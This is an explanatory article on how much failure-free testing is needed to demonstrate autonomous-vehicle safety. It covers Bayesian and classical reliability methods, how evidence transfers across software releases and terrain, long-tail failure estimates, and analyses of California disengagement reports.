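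The website Driverless Future makes a fair objection to counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. On the site's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, counting crashes would lengthen the test by only about 9%.

The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* makes a more serious objection, that RAND asked the wrong question. Society licenses teenagers after a very basic test, without proof that they are safe, and withdraws the licence if they drive badly. On this view, a developer need only show that its vehicle is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver. That shortens the test, because 27.5 million miles without a death would rule out a death rate ten times that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that such a test might need fewer miles. By their formula, a fleet that is truly 20% safer than humans would need about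 2.8 billion miles to show that it is no more than 20% worse, a quarter of the 11 billion. But a developer could not drive 2.8 billion miles before release, so the objection helps only if the public will accept a wide margin.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark would change during a test that takes decades. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Their table supports this for deaths, but it also shows that a modest fleet could rule out a crash rate worse than the human one in about a month of crash-free driving.

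### Why very high targets are out of reach

The failure-free distance a test must cover grows in proportion to the reliability being claimed. An off-road team driving at 15 kilometres per hour can cover its 300 kilometres in 20 hours. To claim 10,000 kilometres between interventions, it needs 30,000 failure-free kilometres, which take 2,000 hours, or most of a year with one vehicle and one shift of drivers. To claim a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers, a road-vehicle developer needs 27.5 billion failure-free miles.

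Software engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis. Civil aviation required critical systems to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this requirement reasonable, since 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of service. They asked whether anyone could show that a particular program met it.

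Their central argument concerns an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the software run without failure for a time t0. The observer's probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t0 ÷ (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, the probability is one half, so a failure-free test gives even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. The off-road team with 300 failure-free kilometres would have even odds of another 300, but could be 90% sure only of the next 33. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

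Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed the software after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Reliability had improved, but the testing time had risen from 22 to 70 times the estimated mean time to failure. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair also needs a long test run, in case it introduced a new fault.

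The same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using the same formula with program inputs in place of miles. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. One copy of the software would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

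Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts, one of which is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testers also cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates. If the versions actually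 failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

The aviation argument applies less strongly to road vehicles. At 30 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one per three million hours, which is about 300 times less demanding as a target than aviation's one per billion. A developer can also put thousands of vehicles on the road, whereas Butler and Finelli thought that testers of expensive fault-tolerant systems could rarely afford more than ten copies. Waymo's fleet has passed 200 million driverless miles, although those miles were spread across many software releases. A large fleet can therefore test for human-level safety in service, but a small test programme cannot do so in advance, so the public is exposed to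 the risk before the evidence exists.

### Starting from what the assessor already knows

In the clean-run test, 95% confidence means that a vehicle whose failure rate is at or above the highest acceptable rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing. The 95% is not the probability that a vehicle that passes meets its target, which also depends on how common good vehicles are.

Suppose one off-road release in ten has a true average of 1,000 kilometres between interventions, and the other nine average just under 100. If 1,000 releases are each tested over 300 kilometres, about 74 of the 100 good ones and about 45 of the 900 bad ones will pass by finishing without an intervention. A release that passes therefore has only a 62% chance of being good.

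Bayesian inference is a general method for this calculation. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely they believe each possible failure rate to be, and updates it on the test results. Hardly anyone can justify a full prior, because it requires an opinion on every possible rate, and many analysts choose a mathematically convenient curve instead. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that such a curve can give dangerously optimistic results when a test produces few or no failures, because there is too little data to correct a bad choice.

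They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor can justify and then updates it. Their Theorem 1 needs only a few inputs besides the test results and the failure rate p that the assessor wants to claim:

- ε (epsilon) is the engineering goal, the failure rate that the developers were trying to achieve.
- θ (theta) is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the vehicle meets that goal.
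- p_l is a floor, a failure rate that no vehicle could beat because, for example, tyres burst. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death per million billion miles.

Infinitely many priors fit these inputs. The theorem identifies one that gives the claim the least support, which puts all its probability on two failure rates. For a test with no failures, these rates are ε, with probability θ, and a rate just above p, with probability 1 − θ.

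It is easy to see why this is the worst case. The assessor is confident that the rate is ε or better, so the least favourable assumption is that it is no better than ε. The rest of the belief belongs to vehicles that do not meet the claim. If some of those were very bad, a clean test would soon rule them out. The hardest to rule out are vehicles that only just miss the claimed rate, so the theorem assumes that they all do. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

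θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately:

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to RAND's problem. The claim is that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver, and the engineering goal is to be 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million clean miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The table adds the case of even odds, and the off-road vehicle with a claim of 100 kilometres and a goal of 1,000:

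| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean miles to claim human-level road deaths | Clean distance to claim 100 km between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 570 km |
| 50% | 273 million | 330 km |
| 90% | 69 million | 83 km |
| Ordinary clean-run test | 275 million | 300 km |

Prior confidence of 90% cuts the required road testing by three-quarters, but the assessor needs evidence to justify that confidence. Demonstrating the goal by driving would take 27.5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest other sources of evidence, such as failure-free simulation, formal checks on a simple safety subsystem, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks.

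Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that such a record can prove little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in a row. For the off-road goal of 1,000 kilometres, this is demanding but possible, because each earlier vehicle would need a few thousand kilometres of service to show that it had succeeded. For a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, nobody could establish that even one earlier vehicle had succeeded. Evidence from earlier vehicles is therefore most convincing for modest targets, where testing was already practical.

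For modest targets, the formula reduces the number of test miles needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, considers vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. The claim to be supported is one failure per 1,000 miles, and the goal is one per 10,000. Starting from 90% confidence that the vehicles meet the goal, the formula requires about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 for an ordinary failure-free test.

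The method can't support any claim better than the engineering goal. An assessor who started with 90% confidence in 1,000 kilometres between interventions could never claim 2,000, even after 100,000 kilometres without one. Zhao and colleagues see this as a strength, because the conclusion never goes beyond what the assessor was prepared to assert. But a vehicle that averaged 1,000 kilometres between interventions would have almost no chance of driving 100,000 without one. After such a result, the two-point prior is no longer believable, and the assessor should look for evidence to justify a stronger starting belief. The method also requires more driving as the claim approaches the goal. With 90% prior confidence, it requires more than the ordinary test once the claimed failure rate is less than about a third above the goal.

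If one person dies during the road test, the theorem implies that the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 1.6 billion miles to make the claim that previously took 69 million. The ordinary method would require about 435 million. The increase is so large because the least favourable prior changes after a failure. Under the new prior, a vehicle that meets the goal is as good as the floor p_l, so a death would be almost impossible unless the vehicle misses the claim.

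As a result, the required mileage depends on the floor, which no road test could check. If the assessor raised the floor from one death per million billion miles to one per thousand billion, the requirement would drop from about 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the floor from historical statistics on catastrophic hardware failures. That is sensible, but an assessor should show how much the result changes with the estimate.

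Zhao and colleagues warn that the most conservative prior for one question is not the most conservative for another. An assessor who used the prior from Theorem 1 to predict the average failure rate would get an answer that was too optimistic.

### What has to be true for the numbers to hold

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, which requires that the software not change and that the mix of conditions in the test match the mix in use. Peter Bishop, writing on a system-safety mailing list, calculated from RAND's graph that about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would be enough to test a crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. This matters because the failure rate can vary with conditions. The San Diego mail cart,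 for example, needed more help in autumn than in summer.

Each mile must also be independent of the others, meaning that a failure-free mile does not make the next more likely to be failure-free. Repeating a route breaks this assumption. The off-road team might drive its 300 kilometres as 30 laps of a ten-kilometre loop. If the ground and the light stay the same, a vehicle that completes the first lap without an intervention will probably complete the rest without one. In the extreme case, where the first lap determines the result of every other lap, the team has only ten kilometres of evidence. At 95% confidence, that supports a claim of little more than three kilometres between interventions, not 100.

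Finally, observers must notice every failure. If they catch only four out of five, a test with no recorded failures counts for only 80% of its distance, and the team needs 375 kilometres instead of 300. Crashes are hard to miss, but it may go unrecorded when a vehicle narrowly misses a hidden ditch. Missing reports can also distort the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock put reported crashes at 190 per 100 million miles but estimate the true figure at about 382. If a company logged every scrape and compared its rate with the reported human rate, its vehicles could appear more dangerous than human drivers even if they were safer.

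## What a new software release or new terrain does to earlier test evidence

After a long test, a developer usually wants to apply the result to something slightly different, such as the next software release or the same release in a new place. The calculations for a test without failures don't cover this, because they assume that the software and the mix of conditions stay the same. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed and what the assessor can justify about the change.

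### How the mix of ground sets the failure rate

A vehicle's overall failure rate is an average of its rates in each condition, weighted by how much it drives in each:

overall failure rate = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₖλₖ

Here w is the share of the distance driven in a condition, λ (lambda) is the failure rate in that condition, and the shares add up to 1. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, takes the same approach, using a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one for all driving.

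Suppose a vehicle fails once per 10,000 kilometres on gravel road and once per 50 kilometres in tall grass. On a route with 1% grass, its failure rate is:

(0.99 × 1/10,000) + (0.01 × 1/50) ≈ 0.0003 failures per kilometre

That is one failure about every 3,300 kilometres. Other mixes give very different averages:

| Share of distance in tall grass | Mean distance between failures | Share of failures that happen in grass |
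|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 km | 0% |
| 1% | 3,300 km | 67% |
| 10% | 480 km | 96% |
| 50% | 100 km | 99.5% |
| 100% | 50 km | 100% |

Every row uses the same frozen software release. A company could truthfully advertise 3,300 kilometres between failures, but that figure depends as much on the route as on the vehicle.

A test on the route that is 1% grass is also unlikely to reveal the problem. In 1,000 kilometres, the vehicle crosses only 10 kilometres of grass, and it has an 82% chance of doing so without a failure. The chance of no failures in the whole test is 74%, and that result would support a claim of about 330 kilometres between failures at 95% confidence. The claim is true on the test route, but on a route that is half grass it overstates the distance between failures by a factor of more than three.

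The remedy is to keep a separate record for each condition, then combine the measured rates, weighting each by the share of service expected under that condition. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the scope of such a record an "operational slice". One of their examples is dry, daytime city driving at a junction with signals, at 10 to 15 metres per second, on version 5.2 of the software. Even within a slice, they consider successive decisions approximately independent at best, because each moment of driving leads into the next.

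Each slice needs its own test, so testing them all takes a lot of driving. Supporting a claim of just 50 kilometres between failures in grass takes 150 kilometres in grass without a failure, and a vehicle on the route that is 1% grass would have to drive 15,000 kilometres to cover that much. Testers can finish sooner by driving in grass on purpose and using the weights in the formula to correct for the extra grass. But the formula cannot supply a failure rate for a condition that the testers never drove in.

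### Why a repair weakens the old record

A new release can change the failure rate in every condition at once. Suppose test drivers intervene 20 times in 10,000 kilometres with one release, and a single fault causes 12 of those interventions. A perfect repair would leave eight, raising the mean distance between interventions from 500 to 1,250 kilometres.

Retraining a network to make the repair, however, may also change its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the new release mishandles something that the old one handled well, causing an intervention every 200 kilometres on average. It would then average about 170 kilometres between interventions, a third of the old figure. Replaying the 12 old failures would show only that the repair had worked, and a new test drive of 100 kilometres would have a 61% chance of missing the new fault.

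Bloomfield and colleagues include this doubt in their safety-case templates. They expect developers to run regression tests, which check that a retrained component still performs as well as its predecessor. They also suggest releasing the change to a few vehicles first, because its full effect may be hard to determine in advance. When several versions are in service at once, the developer must check that they interact safely and must also count each version's miles separately. Bloomfield and colleagues add that leaving a critical flaw in place may be riskier than updating.

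A long run of improvements doesn't remove the need for these checks. Zhao and colleagues accept that fitting a curve to a falling disengagement rate helps a company plan its tests, but they advise against using the curve to decide whether a vehicle is safe. The rate can trend downward even if some updates made the vehicle worse, and the vehicle's current safety depends on the latest update. If that update made the vehicle much worse, the curve would keep falling until failures began to arrive earlier than predicted.

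### Carrying evidence across a change

Discarding all earlier test evidence after every change would waste useful data, but counting all the old miles toward the new release would assume that the change did no harm. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long used the failure history of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, and that this is harder with software. Medical regulation in the United States uses a similar idea, "substantial equivalence" to an existing device. Such rules don't set how much weight the old record should carry.

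Conservative Bayesian inference can quantify how much weight earlier test evidence should carry. It uses the least favourable prior that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. Zhao and colleagues start with the beliefs they use for a single release and add φ (phi), the assessor's confidence that the failure rate with a new release, or in a new city, is no higher than the old one.

As before, ε is the engineering goal, θ is the confidence that the old release met it, p is the failure rate to be claimed and p_l is the floor that no vehicle could beat. Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that the least favourable prior divides the probability among three possibilities:

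- The old and new rates both equal the goal ε, with probability φ + θ − 1.
- Both rates just miss the claim p, with probability 1 − θ.
- The old rate was at the floor p_l, but the new one just misses the claim, with probability 1 − φ.

After n_A clean miles before the change and n_B after it, each possibility has a weight equal to its probability multiplied by the chance of such a clean record:

both meet the goal: G = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

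both miss the claim: M = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)

only the new one misses: N = (1 − φ) × (1 − p_l)^n_A × (1 − p)^n_B

confidence in the claim for the new case = G ÷ (G + M + N)

Clean miles before the change reduce M but barely affect N, because an almost perfect old release would be expected to have a clean record. Only clean miles after the change can rule out that the new release is worse.

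The table shows how much further testing the new case needs to reach 95% confidence. It assumes that the assessor began with 90% confidence in the old release, which then drove just far enough to support the same claim at 95% confidence. That distance was 69 million miles without a death for human-level road deaths, or 83 kilometres without an intervention for an off-road claim of 100 kilometres between interventions. The figures for road deaths are from Zhao and colleagues. The off-road figures apply their formula with a goal of 1,000 kilometres and a negligible floor.

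| Confidence that the new case is no worse | Further clean miles, road-death claim | Further clean distance, off-road claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | 24 km |
| 80% | 170 million | 220 km |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the new release is no worse than the old one, the new release still needs more than a quarter as much testing as the old one did. At 80% confidence, it needs over twice as much. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. They explain that the assessor began with strong confidence that the old release met the goal, but believes only that the new release is probably no worse than the old one.

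Extra evidence about the old release can increase the distance the new release must drive. If the old off-road release had driven 1,000 clean kilometres instead of 83, the new one would need about 300 clean kilometres instead of 220 to reach 80% confidence. This is because a very long clean record makes it more likely that the old release was almost perfect, and the least favourable prior combines an almost perfect old release with a new one that does not meet the claim. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the method gives no confidence in the new case, however clean the records are.

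### From winter to summer, and from road to rough ground

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a paper from August, give the new setting a starting belief of its own. Their vehicle drives in one city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer, with no change to its software. They count failures per scenario, meaning a short episode of driving, and require the prior to satisfy three constraints:

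- The assessor has confidence θ that the winter failure probability is at or below a small value ε.
- The assessor has the same confidence θ that the summer failure probability is at or below ε.
- The assessor has confidence φ that the summer failure probability is no higher than the winter one.

In their example, ε is one failure in 10,000 scenarios, θ is 80% and φ is 90%. The claim is that the vehicle fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. To justify φ, they suppose that adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

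With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the paper reports 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, though each additional winter scenario contributes less than the one before. The paper concludes that 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting (winter) can replace about 120 from the new one (summer), a ratio of roughly eight to one.

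The reported confidence levels look too high. With no winter evidence, the formula for a single setting gives 82.7% confidence after 200 clean summer scenarios. A prior that meets all three constraints produces exactly that figure, so the reported 84.4% can't be the worst case. The reported rate at which winter scenarios can replace summer ones is more plausible, since under the same constraints 1,000 winter scenarios could replace at most about 160 summer ones.

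The choice of φ is a weaker point. A fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% is a good reason to expect summer to be easier, but the calculation doesn't derive 90% confidence from those two shares. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave both a firmer basis for φ and the treatment of software changes to future work.

A move from road to rough ground violates the "no worse" assumption because it increases the share of adverse scenarios. In the example of gravel and tall grass, the failure rate is 200 times higher in the grass. An assessor who knew how grass affects laser scanners would set φ close to zero, and under Zhao and colleagues' theorem the gravel record would then contribute nothing. A clean record in tall grass, however, is good evidence for a claim about gravel, so a team that plans to work on both has reason to test in the grass first.

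The assessor could make a weaker assumption, for example that the vehicle fails at most 200 times as often in grass as on gravel. Then 10,000 kilometres on gravel without a failure would count as 50 in grass. But someone would have to justify the figure of 200, most obviously by testing the vehicle in grass.

A developer can at least limit the harm while gathering new evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which the service expands only as far as a cautious prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period allows. Each stage completed without failure strengthens the prediction for the next. An off-road team could do something similar by starting at walking pace along the edge of a meadow.

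### Estimating the share of failures nobody has seen

All these methods require the assessor to know which conditions matter. Testers also want to know how many kinds of failure they have not yet seen, and their own log provides some evidence of this.

Suppose an off-road team sorts 40 interventions by cause and finds that 15 were each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next intervention will be of a new kind:

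interventions that were the only one of their kind ÷ all interventions = 15 ÷ 40 = 0.375

The chance that the 41st intervention will be of a new kind is roughly 37%. Of the first 40 interventions, 15 were each the only one of their kind, so one picked at random has a 15 in 40 chance of being different in kind from the other 39. The 41st should be new about as often. With so few interventions, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

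The estimate also implies a limit on what repairs can achieve. If the 40 interventions came from 4,000 kilometres of driving, the vehicle averages 100 kilometres between them. Suppose the team repairs every kind of failure it has seen, perfectly and without side effects. The unseen kinds still cause interventions at 37.5% of the old rate, so the average rises to about 270 kilometres. To improve it further, the team has to find more kinds of failure.

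The formula assumes that the interventions are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Forty interventions on laps of the same loop would mostly repeat one another, making the estimate too low for anywhere else. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for a change of conditions when testers know how the mix has changed and the change is bounded. The method weights each test result by how much more common its conditions will be in service than they were in the test. A result from grass would count 50 times if grass made up 1% of the test driving and 50% of the driving in service. The method could not correct for grass if the test included none. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if failure probabilities can change arbitrarily from one moment to the next, because past results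 would then carry no information about future ones.

The estimated chance of seeing a new kind of failure also depends on how kinds are defined. A team that labelled all 40 interventions "perception error" would estimate no chance of a new kind. If it recorded the exact plant, slope and sun angle each time, every intervention would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports this effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. When 14 activities were divided into 78 finer categories by sensor tilt and movement intensity, a larger share of the data fell into categories with too few examples. A definition from Li and colleagues suits vehicles well: a failure is new if no existing fix would deal with it.

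Testers who check the estimate every evening and stop at the first good result tend to stop too early. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often testers check it. They tried it on records of AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. With perfect labelling, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. They also point out that no number of tests chosen in advance is sure to be enough, because the failures could be spread over so many rare kinds that testing would hardly reduce the chance of a new one.

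### Koopman's long tail of surprises

Philip Koopman, one of the two critics of the drive-and-patch cycle, has argued for years that driving has this problem. In a long-tailed distribution, a large share of the total probability belongs to events that are each very rare. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, compared two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One has a short list of possible surprises and the other a very long one. Each drives a billion test miles, and engineers then repair everything they have seen:

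| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between appearances of each kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | practically all, about 10 times each | about 1,000 |
| Distance between surprises before repairs | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | with luck, none are left | 1.01 million miles |

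For the vehicle with the long list, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful repairs improve reliability by 1%. Engineers could not have predicted this from the failure rate alone, because both vehicles would have had about 1,000 surprises during the test. They could have told the vehicles apart with the Good–Turing estimate, which is based on the surprises that occur only once. About 99% of the surprises from the long list would have occurred only once, compared with almost none from the short list.

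A real vehicle's surprises probably come from both a short list of causes and a long one. If half came from each, repairs would soon double the distance between surprises to about two million miles, after which progress would almost stop. Koopman calls this a ceiling, and his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a long tail of rare surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through test driving and fixing failures alone.

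The numbers in the example are invented, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The length of the list of rare cases depends partly on how far each repair generalises. If retraining on one boulder hidden in grass taught the vehicle to handle every object hidden in vegetation, thousands of rare cases would become one. Koopman accepts that engineers can use road data to anticipate whole classes of unusual situations, and that doing so will help.

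In the essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman observes that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. If a person is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, for example, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it can't contain every arrangement of them. Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails to correct a case even after engineers have identified it, and he speculates that end-to-end networks make this more likely. The world also keeps changing, and every new city brings more surprises.

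The same reasoning applies even more strongly to open country, because plants, soil, slope, water and light combine in more ways than the features of a marked street do, and autonomous vehicles have driven far fewer kilometres there.

Koopman wants vehicles to recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation and ask a remote assistant for help. He warns that this is hard, because learned software tends to be overconfident in those situations. Even if it worked, asking for help might prevent damage to an off-road vehicle, but each request would still count as an intervention.

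## Road-test records: does reliability rise with miles tested?

California required companies testing autonomous cars on its public roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often a person took over. As Claims Journal (2020) pointed out, these figures were self-reported and gave a selective picture, but they were the only standardised measure available to the American public.

### What California asked for

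The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted only failures of the technology and takeovers needed immediately for safety, although the California DMV later described the reports as covering any deactivation. Companies had to decide for themselves which takeovers met the safety condition.

Each report covered a year, from December to November. It described disengagements, including the type of road, the conditions, who or what initiated the disengagement, and the cause in plain language. It also gave the distance each car drove autonomously each month. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists what the reports left out, including driving on private roads or in other states, simulation, and commercial service under a deployment permit.

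A gap in the rule limits every analysis of these reports. Companies gave the type of road for disengagements but did not have to give the distance driven on each type. If a company reported 30 disengagements on city streets and 10 on freeways, nobody could tell which was harder for the car, because it might have driven three times as far in the city. Companies did not have to report the software release either.

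### The first million miles

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the earliest reports, from September 2014 to November 2016. The reports covered 12 manufacturers, whose 144 cars drove 1,116,605 autonomous miles and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. Many were scanned documents in different formats, so the researchers converted them to text and used keywords to sort the disengagements by cause.

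They attributed 64% of disengagements to learned components, about 44% to perception and 20% to planning and control. Hardware and software problems, such as overloaded processors and frozen programs, accounted for most of the rest.

The 64% appears to be based on far fewer than 5,328 disengagements. The breakdown by cause covers five companies, and Banerjee and colleagues excluded Tesla because nearly all its reports fell into the "unknown" category. The other four (Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo) reported 1,431 disengagements, and their percentages imply that learned components caused 921 of these, or 64%. The breakdown omits Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which together reported 3,427. Among the four companies, learned components caused 88% of disengagements at Delphi but only 3% at Volkswagen.

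Later disengagement reports were no easier to interpret. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a US Department of Transportation study, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) examined the reports for 2022 and 2023. Where the cause was known, prediction accounted for about 24% of disengagements, planning for 21% and perception for 17%. But only 4% of the reports had a distinct description, and Khan and colleagues caution that their categories mostly show which function fell short, not why.

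### A correlation of −0.87

Banerjee and colleagues also found that cars tended to disengage less often as their makers accumulated more miles. Across all manufacturers, the correlation between the logarithm of disengagements per mile and the logarithm of cumulative miles was −0.87 (p = 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶). A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling straight line.

They named Volkswagen, Bosch and GM Cruise as the manufacturers that did not follow the pattern of improvement. The annual totals in the same paper suggest a different list:

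| Company | Miles per disengagement, first report | Miles per disengagement, second report |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,244 | 5,170 |
| Delphi | 41 | 19 |
| Nissan | 14 | 141 |
| GM Cruise | 2.1 | 65 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Bosch | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Volkswagen | 57 | no report |

On these totals, Cruise improved about thirtyfold, although its first figure comes from only 285 miles of driving. Delphi and Bosch got worse, but Bosch said its disengagements came from planned experiments in which it injected faults, so its increase may show only that it ran more of them.

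The correlation is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks because it pools all the companies. Waymo drove more than 90% of the miles and had by far the lowest disengagement rate, so part of the correlation reflects differences between companies rather than progress within any of them.

Another part may come from the arithmetic, because the disengagement rate is calculated by dividing by distance. Suppose one company drives 1,000 miles and another drives 100,000, and each reports 100 disengagements for reasons unrelated to distance. Their rates are 0.1 and 0.001 per mile, so a graph of rate against distance slopes steeply downward even though neither company has improved.

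Changes within a single company are better evidence. Waymo's median rate per car fell nearly eightfold over three years, and the spread between its cars shrank. At most other companies the median also fell, but the spread grew. At Delphi, for example, the 75th-percentile rate per car changed by less than half.

### Fitting a growth curve

Engineers use reliability growth models to describe how failures become rarer as a team tests and repairs a system. One of the oldest comes from James Duane, an engineer at General Electric. In the 1960s, he plotted the failures of several machines in development against their running time and found that the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Applied to driving, his power law is:

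N(t) = a × t^b

Here N(t) is the total number of failures by the time the vehicles have driven a distance t, and a and b are constants that the engineer fits to the data. The failure rate at that point is the slope of the curve:

failure rate = a × b × t^(b − 1) = b × N(t) ÷ t

The failure rate is constant if b is 1, falling if b is less than 1, and rising if b is more than 1. A software release that is not modified should give a b of 1 when tested in unchanging conditions.

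Waymo's first two reports are enough for a simple fit. The company had 341 disengagements in its first 424,332 miles and 464 in 1,060,200 miles altogether:

b = ln(464 ÷ 341) ÷ ln(1,060,200 ÷ 424,332) = 0.308 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 0.336

failure rate at 1,060,200 miles = 0.336 × 464 ÷ 1,060,200 ≈ 1 per 6,800 miles

This is better than the average of 5,170 miles for the second report because, according to the curve, the cars were improving throughout the year. Under the same fit, each doubling of the distance between disengagements requires 2^(1 ÷ (1 − b)), or about 2.8, times the cumulative distance. Waymo would need to drive about another two million miles to reach 13,600 miles between disengagements, and more than five million after that to double the figure again.

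A curve with two constants can always be fitted to two points, so this fit can't show that Duane's law is right for Waymo. The curve predicted an average of more than 6,800 miles for the next year. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) gives Waymo's next two figures as 5,600 and 11,000, so the prediction for the first year was too high.

Zhao and colleagues tested the approach more thoroughly, fitting software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They compared the models' forecasts with the disengagements that followed and used the errors to correct later forecasts, a technique called recalibration. This improved the predictions, and they concluded that the models are a powerful way to extrapolate the trend in disengagements.

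### The 2025 reports

The reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than nine million test miles. Nearly half of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A campaign group's press release, Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, compiled the figures for three of the companies:

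| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, both improved from 2024 to 2025. In 2020, The Robot Report put Zoox at 1,627 miles per disengagement over about 100,000 miles, and the company's 2025 figure is 37 times higher.

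Zoox drove about a third as many test miles as Waymo in 2025 but went three times as far between disengagements, so reliability does not simply follow test mileage. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 39,000 to 99,000 miles between disengagements, but even the bottom of that range is well above Waymo's figure.

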